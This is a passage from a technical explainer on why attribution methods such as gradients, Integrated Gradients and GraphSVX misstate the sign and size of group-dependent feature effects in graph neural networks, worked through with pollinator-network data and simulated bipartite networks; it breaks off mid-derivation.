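# Why attribution methods misjudge the direction and size of group-dependent effects in graph neural networks

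## Group-dependent effects and the scores meant to reveal them

Graph neural networks are machine-learning models that take a network as input, such as a citation network, a power grid, or a record of which insects visit which flowers. Researchers train them to predict something about the network, for instance where a link is missing, and often want to know which inputs affected the prediction and in which direction. Attribution methods assign each input a positive or negative number meant to measure its contribution to the model's output.

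A feature has a group-dependent effect when the sign or size of its effect differs between node groups, which are sets of nodes that share a category such as plant genus. Suppose one extra degree of temperature raises an insect's chance of turning up by two percentage points on teasels (*Dipsacus*) and lowers it by two points on viburnums (*Viburnum*). A correct account reports both effects, because their average over equal numbers of teasels and viburnums is zero, which is wrong for both plants. With more genera and features, the account becomes a table with one sign and one size for each pair of group and feature.

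The two genera come from *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (2025), in which Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues trained graph networks on a French survey of pollinators and scored temperature with more than one method. One method gave temperature a positive score for teasels and a negative score for viburnums. Another gave it a positive score for both in all thirty training runs. Either one method is wrong about viburnums, or the two measure different things. The formulas below make the second explanation quite likely.

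### From a network to a predicted link

*Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* defines a graph as a set of nodes and a set of edges connecting them. Each node can have features. In the pollinator survey, one kind of node is an observation session, in which a volunteer watches one flowering plant for 20 minutes and photographs the insects that visit it. The other kind is an insect taxon. An edge joins a session to each taxon seen in it. A session's features include the temperature and the genus of the plant, and the node group "viburnum" consists of all sessions in which the plant was a viburnum.

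Graph neural networks differ from other neural networks in using message passing. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) breaks each layer of it into three steps. Each node first sends a message, computed from its current list of numbers, along its edges. It then combines the messages it receives, and finally updates its numbers using that combination and their previous values. After one layer, a node's numbers reflect its direct neighbours, after two layers they also reflect the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an interactive diagram. *PyG 2.0* (Fey, Sunil and colleagues, 2025), which describes the software library PyTorch Geometric, fits almost all recent designs into this scheme, with messages combined by taking their mean, maximum or sum.

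The graph convolution of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is the layer that matters most here:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

$H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is simply the table of input features $X$. $\tilde A$ records which nodes share an edge, with each node also joined to itself, and $\tilde D$ holds the number of connections of each node. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as "replace negative numbers by zero". In words, each node takes an average of its neighbours' features and its own, multiplies the result by the weights and passes it through the nonlinearity. A node with temperature 18 and two neighbours at 21 and 24, all with equally many connections, enters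 the next step with 21. (When the numbers of connections differ, the weights of the average differ too and need not add up to exactly one.)

A node's temperature affects the representations of its neighbours, whatever group they belong to. The network also applies the same matrix $W$ to every node, so it can respond to temperature in opposite ways in different groups only if something in the input lets it tell the groups apart. The obvious choice is a group label, an input column that records which group each node belongs to.

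To predict links, Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, put two such layers in front of a very simple decoder. The layers turn each node $i$ into a short vector $z_i$ (strictly, into the mean and spread of a random vector), and the probability of a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$\hat A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i^\top z_j}}$$

The predicted probability of a link is near one when two vectors point the same way and near zero when they point in opposite directions. Kipf and Welling trained the network on a graph with some of the links removed, then tested whether it could tell the removed links from pairs of nodes with no link. Adding node features markedly improved these predictions on all three citation networks they tried, so it is reasonable to study how features affect such a model's predictions. The design is ten years old and still in use. *Exploring Variational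 Graph Autoencoders for Distribution Grid Data Generation* (2025) lists the inner product as the default decoder in PyTorch Geometric.

Anakok and colleagues adapted the design to two kinds of node. With $\tilde B$ for the normalised table of which session recorded which insect, the vectors of the sessions have the mean

$$\tilde B\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tilde B^\top X\,W^{(1)}\right)W^{(2)}$$

Read from the inside out, the formula first gives each insect a blend of the features of all sessions that recorded it, then gives each session a blend of the results for the insects it recorded. A session's own temperature reaches it only through its insects, mixed with the temperatures of every other session that recorded any of those insects. The decoder also changes slightly, in that some coordinates of the vectors enter the product with a minus sign.

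The output to be explained is connectivity, the average predicted probability of a link over all $n_1$ sessions and $n_2$ insects:

$$f(X)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\hat B_{ij}}{n_1\,n_2}$$

As a side effect of this choice, a score for the temperature of one viburnum session describes how that temperature affects the connectivity of the whole network, including the teasels, and not only that session's links.

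### Four formulas for a score

Write $\phi_{ij}$ for the attribution score of feature $j$ at node $i$. Grad is the slope of the output with respect to that one number, averaged over $K$ copies of the input with a little random noise $E^{(k)}$ added:

$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{g_{ij}\left(X+E^{(1)}\right)+\dots+g_{ij}\left(X+E^{(K)}\right)}{K},\qquad g_{ij}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

This averaging is called SmoothGrad, and Anakok and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to a tenth of the feature's range. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. A variant that averages absolute slopes lacks this property, and because it discards the sign, it cannot show the direction of an effect.

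Grad×Input multiplies the slope by the value of the feature, $x_{ij}\cdot\mathrm{Grad}_{ij}$. Integrated Gradients, or IG, starts from a baseline $X'$, a reference input that is often all zeros or the average, and collects slopes along the straight line from there to the actual input:

$$\phi_{ij} = (x_{ij}-x'_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(X'+\alpha(X-X')\right)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

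Its main appeal is completeness, which means the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

GraphSVX takes a different route, through the Shapley value from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are available. The Shapley value of feature $j$ among $d$ features is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\right]$$

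which is the average change in output when feature $j$ joins, over all orders in which the features could arrive. The number of sets doubles with each new feature, so nobody computes the sum directly for large $d$. Duval and Malliaros draw masks $z$ of zeros and ones over features and nodes instead. A masked feature takes its average value in the data, and a masked node loses its edges. They run the model on each altered graph $z'$ and fit a linear formula $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_k \phi_k z_k$ to the outputs by minimising

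$$\sum_z \pi_z\left(g(z)-f(z')\right)^2,\qquad \pi_z=\frac{M-1}{M\,|z|}\binom{M-1}{|z|}^{-1}$$

where $M$ is the number of features and nodes together and $|z|$ the number left unmasked. The weight $\pi_z$ is largest for masks that keep almost nothing or almost everything, where the influence of a single item is easiest to isolate. The fitted coefficients are the scores. Their proof that these approximate Shapley values assumes a linear model and independent features. A model whose response to temperature flips with the genus isn't linear in its inputs, so the assumption fails exactly where group-dependent effects begin.

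### The arithmetic for one node

A model small enough for pencil and paper shows how far these methods can part ways. Let the probability of a visit to a viburnum be

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{x}}$$

where $x$ is the day's temperature relative to the long-term average, in some convenient unit. Warmer always means fewer visits here, so the effect is negative at every temperature. Now take a session on a cool day, $x=-2$, and leave out the noise in Grad.

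The prediction is $p(-2)=0.881$. The Grad score is the slope, $-p(1-p)=-0.881\times0.119=-0.105$. Grad×Input is $(-2)\times(-0.105)=+0.210$. IG with a baseline of zero integrates the slope from $0$ to $-2$, so its score is the change in the prediction, $p(-2)-p(0)=0.881-0.500=+0.381$.

Grad is negative and the other two are positive, but all three are correct. Grad gives the effect of a slightly warmer day, which would lower the probability. IG gives the effect of this day's temperature compared with an average day's, which raised the probability because the day was cool and viburnum visitors prefer cool weather. A feature with a negative effect can make a positive contribution whenever its value is below the baseline. A similar difference in sign could explain the result for the real viburnums, if the model's slope was positive and the sessions fell mostly on days cooler than the baseline.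 The problem is not limited to toy models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for complete and linear methods, a positive score does not in general imply that raising the feature raises the output.

With a single feature, GraphSVX has only that feature to add to the average, so its score equals the IG score with the average as baseline and can be interpreted the same way.

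Grad and IG also disagree about size. At $x=-6$, where the curve is nearly flat, Grad shrinks to −0.002 while IG grows to +0.498. An analyst who ranks sessions by the size of the score gets opposite orders from the two methods.

The baseline matters even more once a group label enters. Sarpong and Commey consider the product $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. If $x_1$ is a group label and $x_2$ is temperature, the product is a purely group-dependent effect, since temperature matters only in the group labelled 1. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, IG splits the credit evenly, assigning ½ to the label and ½ to temperature. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, it assigns the full 1 to temperature and nothing to the label. The slope with respect to temperature in that group is 1 in both cases. The all-zeros baseline therefore halves the effect credited to temperature by assigning the other half to the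 label, and a reader who looks only at the temperature scores would not notice.

### From node scores to a group score

The step from nodes to groups is a plain average. For group $k$ with $n_k$ nodes,

$$\Phi_{k,j}=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group }k}\phi_{ij}$$

and doing this for every group and feature fills the table of signs and sizes. Adding a second viburnum session to the pencil-and-paper model, on a mild day with $x=1$, gives the following.

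| Viburnum session | Prediction | Grad | Grad×Input | IG, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool day, $x=-2$ | 0.881 | −0.105 | +0.210 | +0.381 |
| Mild day, $x=1$ | 0.269 | −0.197 | −0.197 | −0.231 |
| Group score | | −0.151 | +0.007 | +0.075 |

The Grad score has the right sign, and the Grad×Input scores nearly cancel. The IG score is positive, even though warmth is only harmful in this group, because the two days were on average cooler than the baseline. Moving the baseline to the mean of the two days ($x=-0.5$), with the same model and data, makes the IG group score negative (−0.048).

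Grad succeeds here partly because the model is simple, with a slope that has the same sign everywhere. If visits peaked at a moderate temperature, the slopes in one group would differ in sign from session to session, and their average would depend on which days the volunteers went out. The group would then arguably have no single sign to recover.

GraphSVX can't be averaged in this way because, in the form used for connectivity, it returns one coefficient per feature for the whole network and no separate scores for the nodes. Anakok and colleagues therefore altered it. To score group $k$, they set the masked features to their average values as before, and also set all features of the nodes outside group $k$ to average values. They then fit a separate regression for each group. This requires the model to make predictions for networks that no survey would produce. When the group is viburnums,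 for example, all sessions at other plants are treated as if they took place under identical, average conditions. Duval and Malliaros had proposed their own extension for subsets of nodes, but it explains the average prediction for the nodes in the subset, whereas the altered version still explains the connectivity of the whole network.

### Measuring success

Checking a group score requires the true effect, which is rarely known outside simulations. The designer of a simulation can add known effects to the data, along with noise features that affect nothing. Anakok and colleagues check the scores against these in two ways, one for direction and one for importance.

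For direction, they report the share of positive effects that received a positive score and, separately, the share of negative effects that received a negative score. A method that gives every effect a positive score, as three of the four methods very nearly did in one of their simulations, gets shares of 1.0 and 0.0, although it has no information about signs. With nine positive effects and one negative, its plain accuracy would be 90%. Balanced sign accuracy, the mean of the two shares, does not depend on the mix of positive and negative effects and gives this method $(1.0+0.0)/2=0.5$. A method that gives every effect a negative score also gets 0.5. A coin toss does too on average, but with both shares at about 0.5.

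To measure importance, they use the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, on the absolute values of the scores. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen feature with a real effect has a larger absolute score than a randomly chosen noise feature. Suppose two real features score 0.9 and −0.4, and two noise features score 0.5 and −0.1. The real feature has the larger absolute score in three of the four pairings (0.9 is larger than both noise values, 0.4 only larger than 0.1), so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and an AUC well below that means the method tends to give noise features the larger absolute scores.

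The two measures are independent. The all-positive method can reach an AUC of 1.0, and a method with perfect signs can fail to separate real effects from noise. Multiplying every score by a hundred changes neither measure, so neither tests the size of an effect, such as the two percentage points per degree in the opening example. A high AUC supports the claim that temperature matters more than noise, but not any claim about how much it matters.

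### World, model and score

The question of whether warmth is bad for viburnums' visitors combines three questions. The first is whether warm days keep insects away from viburnums, which field data and experiments can help answer. The second is whether the trained model predicts lower connectivity when the temperatures entered for the viburnum sessions rise by a degree, which can be answered by changing the inputs and rerunning the model. The third is whether the attribution method returns a negative score when the model's response is negative, which can be answered only by comparing the score with that response. In practice, people tend to draw conclusions about the insects from the score alone.

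Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even under ideal conditions. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither is checked against how the phenomenon works, so a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model could still describe a different process that leads to the same predictions. Oh and Jin accept that reliability is enough to justify believing a model's predictions, but deny that it is enough to justify claims about mechanism. On their view, scores can suggest hypotheses if theory or experiment provides outside support.

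That seems right, though an ecologist might need only a predictive association, such as fewer insects at viburnums on warm days, and not a mechanism. Even then, reliability gives limited assurance because it is usually an average over the whole network. A genus with one session in a hundred hardly affects that average, so a model could predict links very well and still get that genus's response to temperature backwards.

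One must also choose which of these questions to answer with a score. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this choice for Shapley values. When features are correlated, as temperature and time of year are, one can replace a missing feature without regard to the others, which keeps the score true to the model. One can also infer it from the others, which keeps the score true to the data but may credit a feature that the model never uses. A different choice worked better in each of the paper's two applications, credit risk and biological discovery. GraphSVX, which fills in averages, keeps the score true to the model.

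The designer of a simulation knows which effects were planted in the data, but not whether a trained model learned them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on artificial pictures in which objects at the centre and objects at the edge both determined the correct answer. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. A faithful method would have given the central objects a score of zero, which would have counted as an error in a test against the planted effects. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand, so that they knew what it computed. Training a graph network on planted effects does not provide that knowledge. If its group score for viburnums has the wrong sign, the network may never have learned the effect, the node scores may measure something other than the slope, or averaging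 may have cancelled out scores that were individually correct.

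## Simulated networks where each feature has one effect

A feature that pushes every node in the same direction is the easiest case for a group score, because averaging can't hide any group's own effect. In a study posted as a preprint in March 2025 and published in *Ecological Modelling* in January 2026, Anakok and colleagues tested this case first, using artificial networks with planted effects, before applying the four methods to pollinators. Three of the methods identified the real features almost perfectly but gave no information about the direction of their effects.

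### How the networks were made

Each artificial network has 1,000 row nodes and 100 column nodes, which play the parts of sessions and insects, and links run only between a row and a column. Every node gets six hidden numbers. Those of the row nodes, $a_{i1},\dots,a_{i6}$, come from a normal distribution with mean 0, those of the column nodes, $b_{j1},\dots,b_{j6}$, from one with mean 1, and both have standard deviation 1. The probability of a link between row $i$ and column $j$ is then

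$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-t_{ij}}},\qquad t_{ij}=a_{i1}b_{j1}+a_{i2}b_{j2}+a_{i3}b_{j3}-a_{i4}b_{j4}-a_{i5}b_{j5}-a_{i6}b_{j6}$$

Because the column numbers average 1, a row node with a high $a_{i1}$ tends to have many links, while one with a high $a_{i4}$ tends to have few. For example, if a column node's six numbers are all 1 and a row node's are all 0, their chance of a link is 0.50. Raising $a_{i1}$ to 1 increases it to 0.73, and raising $a_{i4}$ to 1 instead reduces it to 0.27. About 16% of the column numbers are negative, which reverses the effect, so each feature has one effect only on average over a node's possible partners.

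The model receives the six numbers of each row node as features, along with a column of ones and some columns of noise. The column nodes have only a constant as a feature. The model is the bipartite variational graph auto-encoder from the previous section, which Anakok and colleagues developed earlier in *Bipartite Graph Variational Auto-Encoder with Fair Latent Representation* (2024). Training rewards it for reproducing the links and penalises it when the distributions of its node vectors differ from a fixed prior. Its decoder has the same form as the formula that generated the links, so the model could in principle represent the truth exactly, which makes this a favourable test. Anakok and colleagues generated and trained on 30 networks per setting and scored the effect of each feature on connectivity.

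### Right features, wrong signs

Setting 1.A has no groups and 50 noise features. Setting 1.D has four groups, with the same effect in each.

| | GraphSVX | Grad | Grad×Input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A, positive effects scored positive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.A, negative effects scored negative | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| 1.A, AUC | 0.997 | 0.879 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 1.D, positive effects scored positive | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.967 |
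| 1.D, negative effects scored negative | 0.017 | 1.000 | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| 1.D, AUC | 0.942 | 0.853 | 0.803 | 0.939 |

Setting 1.A has 90 negative effects, three in each of 30 networks. Grad gave all of them negative scores. IG and GraphSVX gave all of them positive scores, and Grad×Input did so for all but one. IG was better than Grad at ranking features by importance. Pairing each of the six real features with each of the 50 noise features gives 300 pairs per network. IG ranked the real feature higher in essentially all of them, while Grad got about 36 of the 300 wrong.

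Besides changing the grouping, Setting 1.D has only one noise feature and adds a training penalty based on the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). The HSIC measures statistical dependence and, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when two sets of variables are independent. The penalty discourages the model from encoding two chosen feature columns in its node vectors. Anakok and colleagues expected those columns to get low scores, and on average they did. The AUC calculation counts the penalised columns as noise, so the AUCs in the two settings don't measure quite the same thing.

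Grad again got every sign right, so grouping alone does not appear to harm it. The evidence is slightly weaker than the four groups suggest, because the averages may have been taken over all nodes at once rather than within each group. All the sign rates in 1.D are multiples of one sixtieth, which is what a single score per feature would give with two unpenalised features of each direction in 30 networks. This hardly affects the conclusion, because if a feature's slopes have the same sign at every node, their average has that sign in any subset of nodes.

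### Why the average loses the direction

The explanation that follows, including its numbers, is this reference's own. It starts from a feature whose values lie symmetrically around zero, as all the features here do. Let $f(x)$ be the output as a function of that feature, and let

$$\tilde f(x)=f(-x)$$

be a second model in which the effect runs the other way. Its slope at $x$ is $-f'(-x)$, so value times slope is

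$$x\,\tilde f'(x)=(-x)\,f'(-x)$$

This is what the first model gives at $-x$. Since $x$ and $-x$ are equally common in the data, the average over nodes is the same for both models. The minus signs from the value and the slope cancel. The average is also the same for IG with a baseline of zero, whose score for a single feature is $f(x)-f(0)$, because the reversed model gives the same scores to different nodes. The average slope has only one minus sign, so it changes sign.

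A straight line and a gentle curve show the two forms this can take. Suppose four nodes have the values −2, −1, 1 and 2. The straight model is $f(x)=0.5x$, and the curved model is $f(x)=0.5x+0.1x^2$, which also rises throughout this range. Each model has a reversed version that falls. The table gives the IG scores.

| Value of feature | Straight, rising | Straight, falling | Curved, rising | Curved, falling |
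|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.0 | +1.0 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Average IG score | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average slope (Grad) | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

With a straight line, the average is zero in both directions. In a real sample of 1,000 nodes, the feature's mean would differ from zero by about 0.03, so the average would not be exactly zero, and its sign would depend on whether the feature's mean was above or below zero. With a curve, the average is the same positive number in both directions because it comes entirely from the squared term. If the curve bent downwards ($-0.1x^2$), both averages would be −0.25. Grad×Input follows the same pattern, with averages of 0 for the straight models and +0.5 for the curved ones.

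The same argument holds for models with more than one feature. In the simulation, a lowering feature is equivalent to a raising feature with its column multiplied by −1, because the normal distribution it comes from is symmetric. A network trained on the flipped column can make the same predictions by flipping the weights attached to it, and randomly initialised training is equally likely to produce either version. The same applies to GraphSVX, which compares the actual values with their average, because that average is close to zero and flips along with the column. So for all three methods, a lowering feature is exactly as likely to get a positive score as a raising one, and more data or a better-trained model wouldn't change this.

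If the chance of a positive score is $p$ for features with positive effects and for those with negative effects, the share of positive effects scored positive should be about $p$ and the share of negative effects scored negative about $1-p$, so the two shares should add up to about 1. In setting 1.A, the sums calculated here from the published rates are 1.000 for GraphSVX, 1.011 for Grad×Input and 1.000 for IG. In 1.D they are 1.000, 0.933 and 0.984. The largest gap from 1, for Grad×Input in 1.D, is well within what chance would produce with 60 scores of each kind. Balanced sign accuracy is half of each sum, so it is between 0.47 and 0.51 for these three methods in both settings, while Grad's is 1.

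### The choice of zero

The symmetry can be broken by something as mundane as the units of a feature. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained an ordinary neural network on simulated data in which the outcome was

$$Y=X_1+X_2+X_3^2+X_4+\text{noise}$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ have identical effects, but $X_1$ has mean 0 and $X_2$ has mean 2. If the model fits well, the Grad×Input scores average 0 for $X_1$ and 2 for $X_2$. If $X_2$ lowered the outcome instead, its scores would average −2, which has the correct sign. Moving the IG baseline from zero to the average of the data removes this information about direction, because an average value of $X_2$ then contributes nothing.

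So an analyst who uses temperatures of 15 to 30 degrees Celsius with a baseline of zero may well recover the sign of the effect. An analyst who first subtracts the mean, a routine step before training, will not, even though the model could make identical predictions in both cases. Features that cannot be negative, such as the proportion of land under forest, avoid this problem with a zero baseline unless they are centred.

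Koenen and Wright criticize Grad rather than the methods that lose the sign. For a linear model with coefficient $\beta$, they hold that an ideal score should be proportional to $\beta x$, and they consider plain gradients unsuitable for measuring a feature's contribution to an individual prediction. Shapley values give $\beta x$ minus $\beta$ times the mean of $x$, which averages to zero over the data by construction. Scoring by $\beta x$ is a reasonable standard for explaining one prediction but a poor one for reading a direction from an average. Grad's average keeps the sign because Grad gives $\beta$ regardless of $x$, which is the property they criticize.

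### What the average picks up instead

The symmetry explains why raising and lowering features are scored alike, but not why nearly all of them got positive scores or why IG separated them so well from noise features. If the trained model were linear and every node counted equally, the average scores would be close to zero for both real and noise features.

Curvature is one possible answer, and the structure of the graph is another that applies even without curvature. Kipf and Welling's normalisation divides a message from a node with $d$ links to a node with $d'$ links by $\sqrt{d\,d'}$. A row node with $d$ links sends $d$ such messages, so if its partners all have similar numbers of links, its total influence grows with $\sqrt d$. A row node with 64 links then has a total influence of 8 units, and one with 36 links has 6. The planted effects determine which nodes have the most links.

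| Feature and its weight in the model | Node with value +1 | Node with value −1 | Average of value × slope | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising, +1 | 64 links, score +8 | 36 links, score −6 | +1 | +7 |
| Lowering, −1 | 36 links, score −6 | 64 links, score +8 | +1 | −7 |
| Noise, +0.2 | 50 links, score +1.4 | 50 links, score −1.4 | 0 | +1.4 |

For a raising feature, nodes with positive values have more links, so they dominate the average. For a lowering feature, nodes with negative values dominate, and their scores are positive because a negative value is multiplied by a negative slope. Both averages are +1. A noise feature is unrelated to the number of links, so its scores cancel. This matches the pattern for IG in setting 1.A, where all six real features have positive scores and noise has much smaller ones. GraphSVX would behave the same way, because replacing a whole column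 with its average changes the output of such a model by the sum of the same products. This sketch is also this reference's own. It omits the second layer, the nonlinearity and the decoder, so it shows one way the pattern could arise but doesn't establish that it arose this way in the trained networks.

It would also make the averages a distorted measure of an effect's size. A feature with half the weight and half the influence on the number of links (about 56 against 42) gets 0.5 × (7.5 − 6.5)/2 = 0.25, which is a quarter of the full-weight feature's score, although its effect is half as large. The averages still rank the features in the correct order, which is all the AUC measures.

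One simple explanation for Grad's lower AUC in the same table is that training leaves some weight on the noise columns by chance, and this weight adds directly to the average slope, where nothing cancels it. An earlier, smaller experiment suggests that training does leave such weights. In the March 2024 slides *Analyse de l'impact de variables environnementales sur les réseaux plantes-pollinisateurs*, Anakok simulated networks with one feature that raises connectivity, one that lowers it and one that is noise. When he changed the noise feature's values, the trained model's predicted connectivity also changed. A sizeable Grad score for that feature would then be faithful to the model, although the AUC would count it as a mistake.

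The same slides give an example of good link prediction that reveals little about the features. The network with the three features reached an AUC of 0.822, and a network that received only an identifying code for each node reached 0.821. Changing the two real features still moved the predicted connectivity in the right directions.

### Keeping the sign

The node-level IG scores still contain the direction of the effect, which is lost only when they are averaged. In the table of straight and curved models, the scores rise with the feature's value in the rising models and fall with it in the falling ones, so a regression line through them has a slope of +0.5 or −0.5. Anakok used this kind of regression in the 2024 slides, fitting a line to each feature's values and IG scores and taking its slope as the group-level result. It got every sign right, as Grad did, while the Shapley method scored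 0.4. The regression was slightly worse at telling real features from noise, scoring 0.83 against 0.86 for Grad and 0.93 for Shapley. A third variant, which computed IG after giving all nodes the same feature values, also got every sign right and reached 0.90.

This strongly supports the symmetry argument, since the regression uses the same kind of IG score and changes only how the scores are combined. The published study averages the scores, and using the regression there might well have made IG work in settings 1.A and 1.D.

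Averaging absolute values is a more common remedy for cancellation, and it solves a different problem. *AtP* (2024), on a method for finding which components of a language model drive its behaviour, averages the magnitudes of effects because positive and negative ones often cancel across examples and important components could go unnoticed. It measures the cancellation by

$$1-\frac{\left|\sum I\right|}{\sum |I|}$$

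where $I$ is the effect in one example. The value is 1 when the effects cancel completely and 0 when they all share a sign. For the IG scores in the first worked example it would be 1 for the straight models and 0.67 for the curved ones. The average magnitude is 0.75 in all four columns, so the importance of the feature is back, but rising and falling models remain indistinguishable. Noise features would also stop cancelling, which could cost IG much of its advantage in AUC.

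Mixed signs among node scores are easy to misread as a group-dependent effect. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-risk model in which the applicant's income moved the output more than any other input, yet its attribution took its more common sign in only 53% of cases. The paper explains this partly by interactions, with income raising the predicted risk for large loans and lowering it for others. That may be right, but if the scores measure distance from a baseline, an income effect in the same direction for every applicant would also produce a figure near 50%, provided about half of them earned more than the baseline. Counting signs can't separate the two explanations, but plotting the scores against income would help.

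Anakok and colleagues recommend combining methods, and in their own application they take importance from IG and Grad×Input and the sign from Grad. This works very well in setting 1.A, where IG singles out the six real features and Grad gives the correct sign for each. Grad's tendency to overrate noise matters little here because IG selects the features. The combination gives a ranked list of features with directions, but not the amount of effect per unit of each feature, because the magnitude and the sign come from different quantities and the IG average can be zero for a strong linear effect.

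Grad gets the sign right only if the model's slopes also agree in sign, at least on average, across the nodes that go into each score. They do here because each feature has one planted direction, which the model has evidently learned. When the direction depends on the group, as in settings 1.B and 1.C, Grad makes sign errors too.

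## Simulated networks where two groups respond in opposite ways

In settings 1.B and 1.C, Anakok and colleagues planted effects whose sign depends on the node group. They did this without changing how the links arise. Each row node $i$ still has hidden numbers $a_{i1},a_{i2},\dots$, half of which raise its chance of a link and half of which lower it. The change is in what the model receives. Each pair of group $k$ and feature $j$ has a multiplier $\gamma_{kj}$ of 1, −1 or 0, and a node in group $k$ enters the model with

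$$x_{ij}=\begin{cases}\gamma_{kj}\,a_{ij} & \text{if }\gamma_{kj}\neq 0\\ \text{fresh random noise} & \text{if }\gamma_{kj}=0\end{cases}$$

Suppose each node has a hidden number, and higher values make links more likely. In a group with multiplier 1, nodes with high recorded values have many links. In a group with multiplier −1, a hidden value of 2 is recorded as −2, so nodes with high recorded values have few links. With multiplier 0, the recorded value is unrelated to the links. The hidden number affects links in the same way in every group, but the recorded value has opposite effects in the groups with multipliers 1 and −1. A model given only the recorded values has to treat this as a group-dependent effect.

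Setting 1.B has two groups, one raising and one lowering feature, one noise column, and multipliers of 1 and −1. Setting 1.C has three raising and three lowering features, six noise columns, and all three multipliers. Both settings use the same number and size of networks as setting 1.A.

### The scores

A "cell" is one group paired with one feature, so each cell has one planted effect and one group score. The balanced sign accuracies are calculated from the published shares.

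| | GraphSVX | Grad | Grad×Input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.B, positive effects scored positive | 0.600 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| 1.B, negative effects scored negative | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.544 | 0.433 |
| 1.B, balanced sign accuracy | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1.B, AUC | 0.546 | 0.267 | 0.608 | 0.733 |
| 1.C, positive effects scored positive | 0.500 | 0.867 | 0.527 | 0.667 |
| 1.C, negative effects scored negative | 0.497 | 0.527 | 0.533 | 0.387 |
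| 1.C, balanced sign accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1.C, AUC | 0.508 | 0.326 | 0.569 | 0.572 |

Grad's balanced sign accuracy falls from 1.00 when each feature has a single effect to 0.66 in 1.B and 0.70 in 1.C. The other three methods were already near 0.5 because the features are symmetric, and they stay there, although they no longer give almost every effect a positive score.

All four methods also get much worse at distinguishing real effects from noise. IG's AUC drops from 1.000 in setting 1.A to 0.733 and 0.572, and Grad drops below chance. In 1.B, each network allows eight comparisons between a cell with a real effect and a noise cell, and the noise cell had the larger Grad score in about six.

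So taking importance from IG and the sign from Grad, which worked in setting 1.A, fails here for both. Anakok and colleagues conclude that no method can consistently estimate the sign when it depends on the group. This conclusion is sound as practical advice, but the results give some reason to doubt that the methods are to blame.

### How many effects were reversed

The paper does not state how the multipliers were chosen, and it is inconsistent about the number of groups in 1.C. Its table of settings lists two groups, as for 1.B, but its text says 1.C has more. The published shares help with both problems. The inferences drawn from them here, like the rest of this section's analysis, are this reference's own.

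Setting 1.B has two groups and two real features, so each network has four group-feature pairs, and the 30 networks have 120. If the shares are plain counts over these networks, the only split that reproduces all eight shares is 30 positive effects and 90 negative ones. This suggests that every network uses the same multipliers, with one positive effect and three negative ones. If so, one feature lowers connectivity in both groups, and only the other has opposite effects in the two groups.

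Grad scored 14 of the 30 positive cells positive and 76 of the 90 negative cells negative. If it got the constant feature right every time, as it did in settings 1.A and 1.D, that accounts for 60 of the 76 and leaves 16 correct scores among the 30 negative cells of the reversing feature. Since 14 and 16 add up to 30, these counts are what we would see if Grad gave the reversing feature the same sign in both groups of each network, positive in 14 networks and negative in 16. Other divisions of the 76 are possible, but this is the simplest. On this reading, the 0.66 combines perfect performance on the constant feature with chance-level performance on the only group-dependent one.

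For 1.C, the smallest numbers that fit are five positive and ten negative cells per network. Two groups and six features allow only twelve cells, so the text is probably right and the table wrong. With three or more groups, a method can score above 0.5 without detecting any difference between the groups. For example, if one feature raises connectivity in two of three groups and another lowers it in two of three, a method that assigns each feature its majority sign in every group is right in four of the six cells. Its balanced sign accuracy is 0.67, close to Grad's 0.70.

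### What a model can learn without a group label

Neither setting gives the model a group label. Suppose the probability of a link is $\sigma(x)$ in one group and $\sigma(-x)$ in the other, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the groups are equally large. A node with $x=2$ has a probability of 0.88 if it belongs to the first group and 0.12 if it belongs to the second. A model that knows only $x$ can do no better than predict the average, and because $\sigma(-x)=1-\sigma(x)$, that average is the same for every node:

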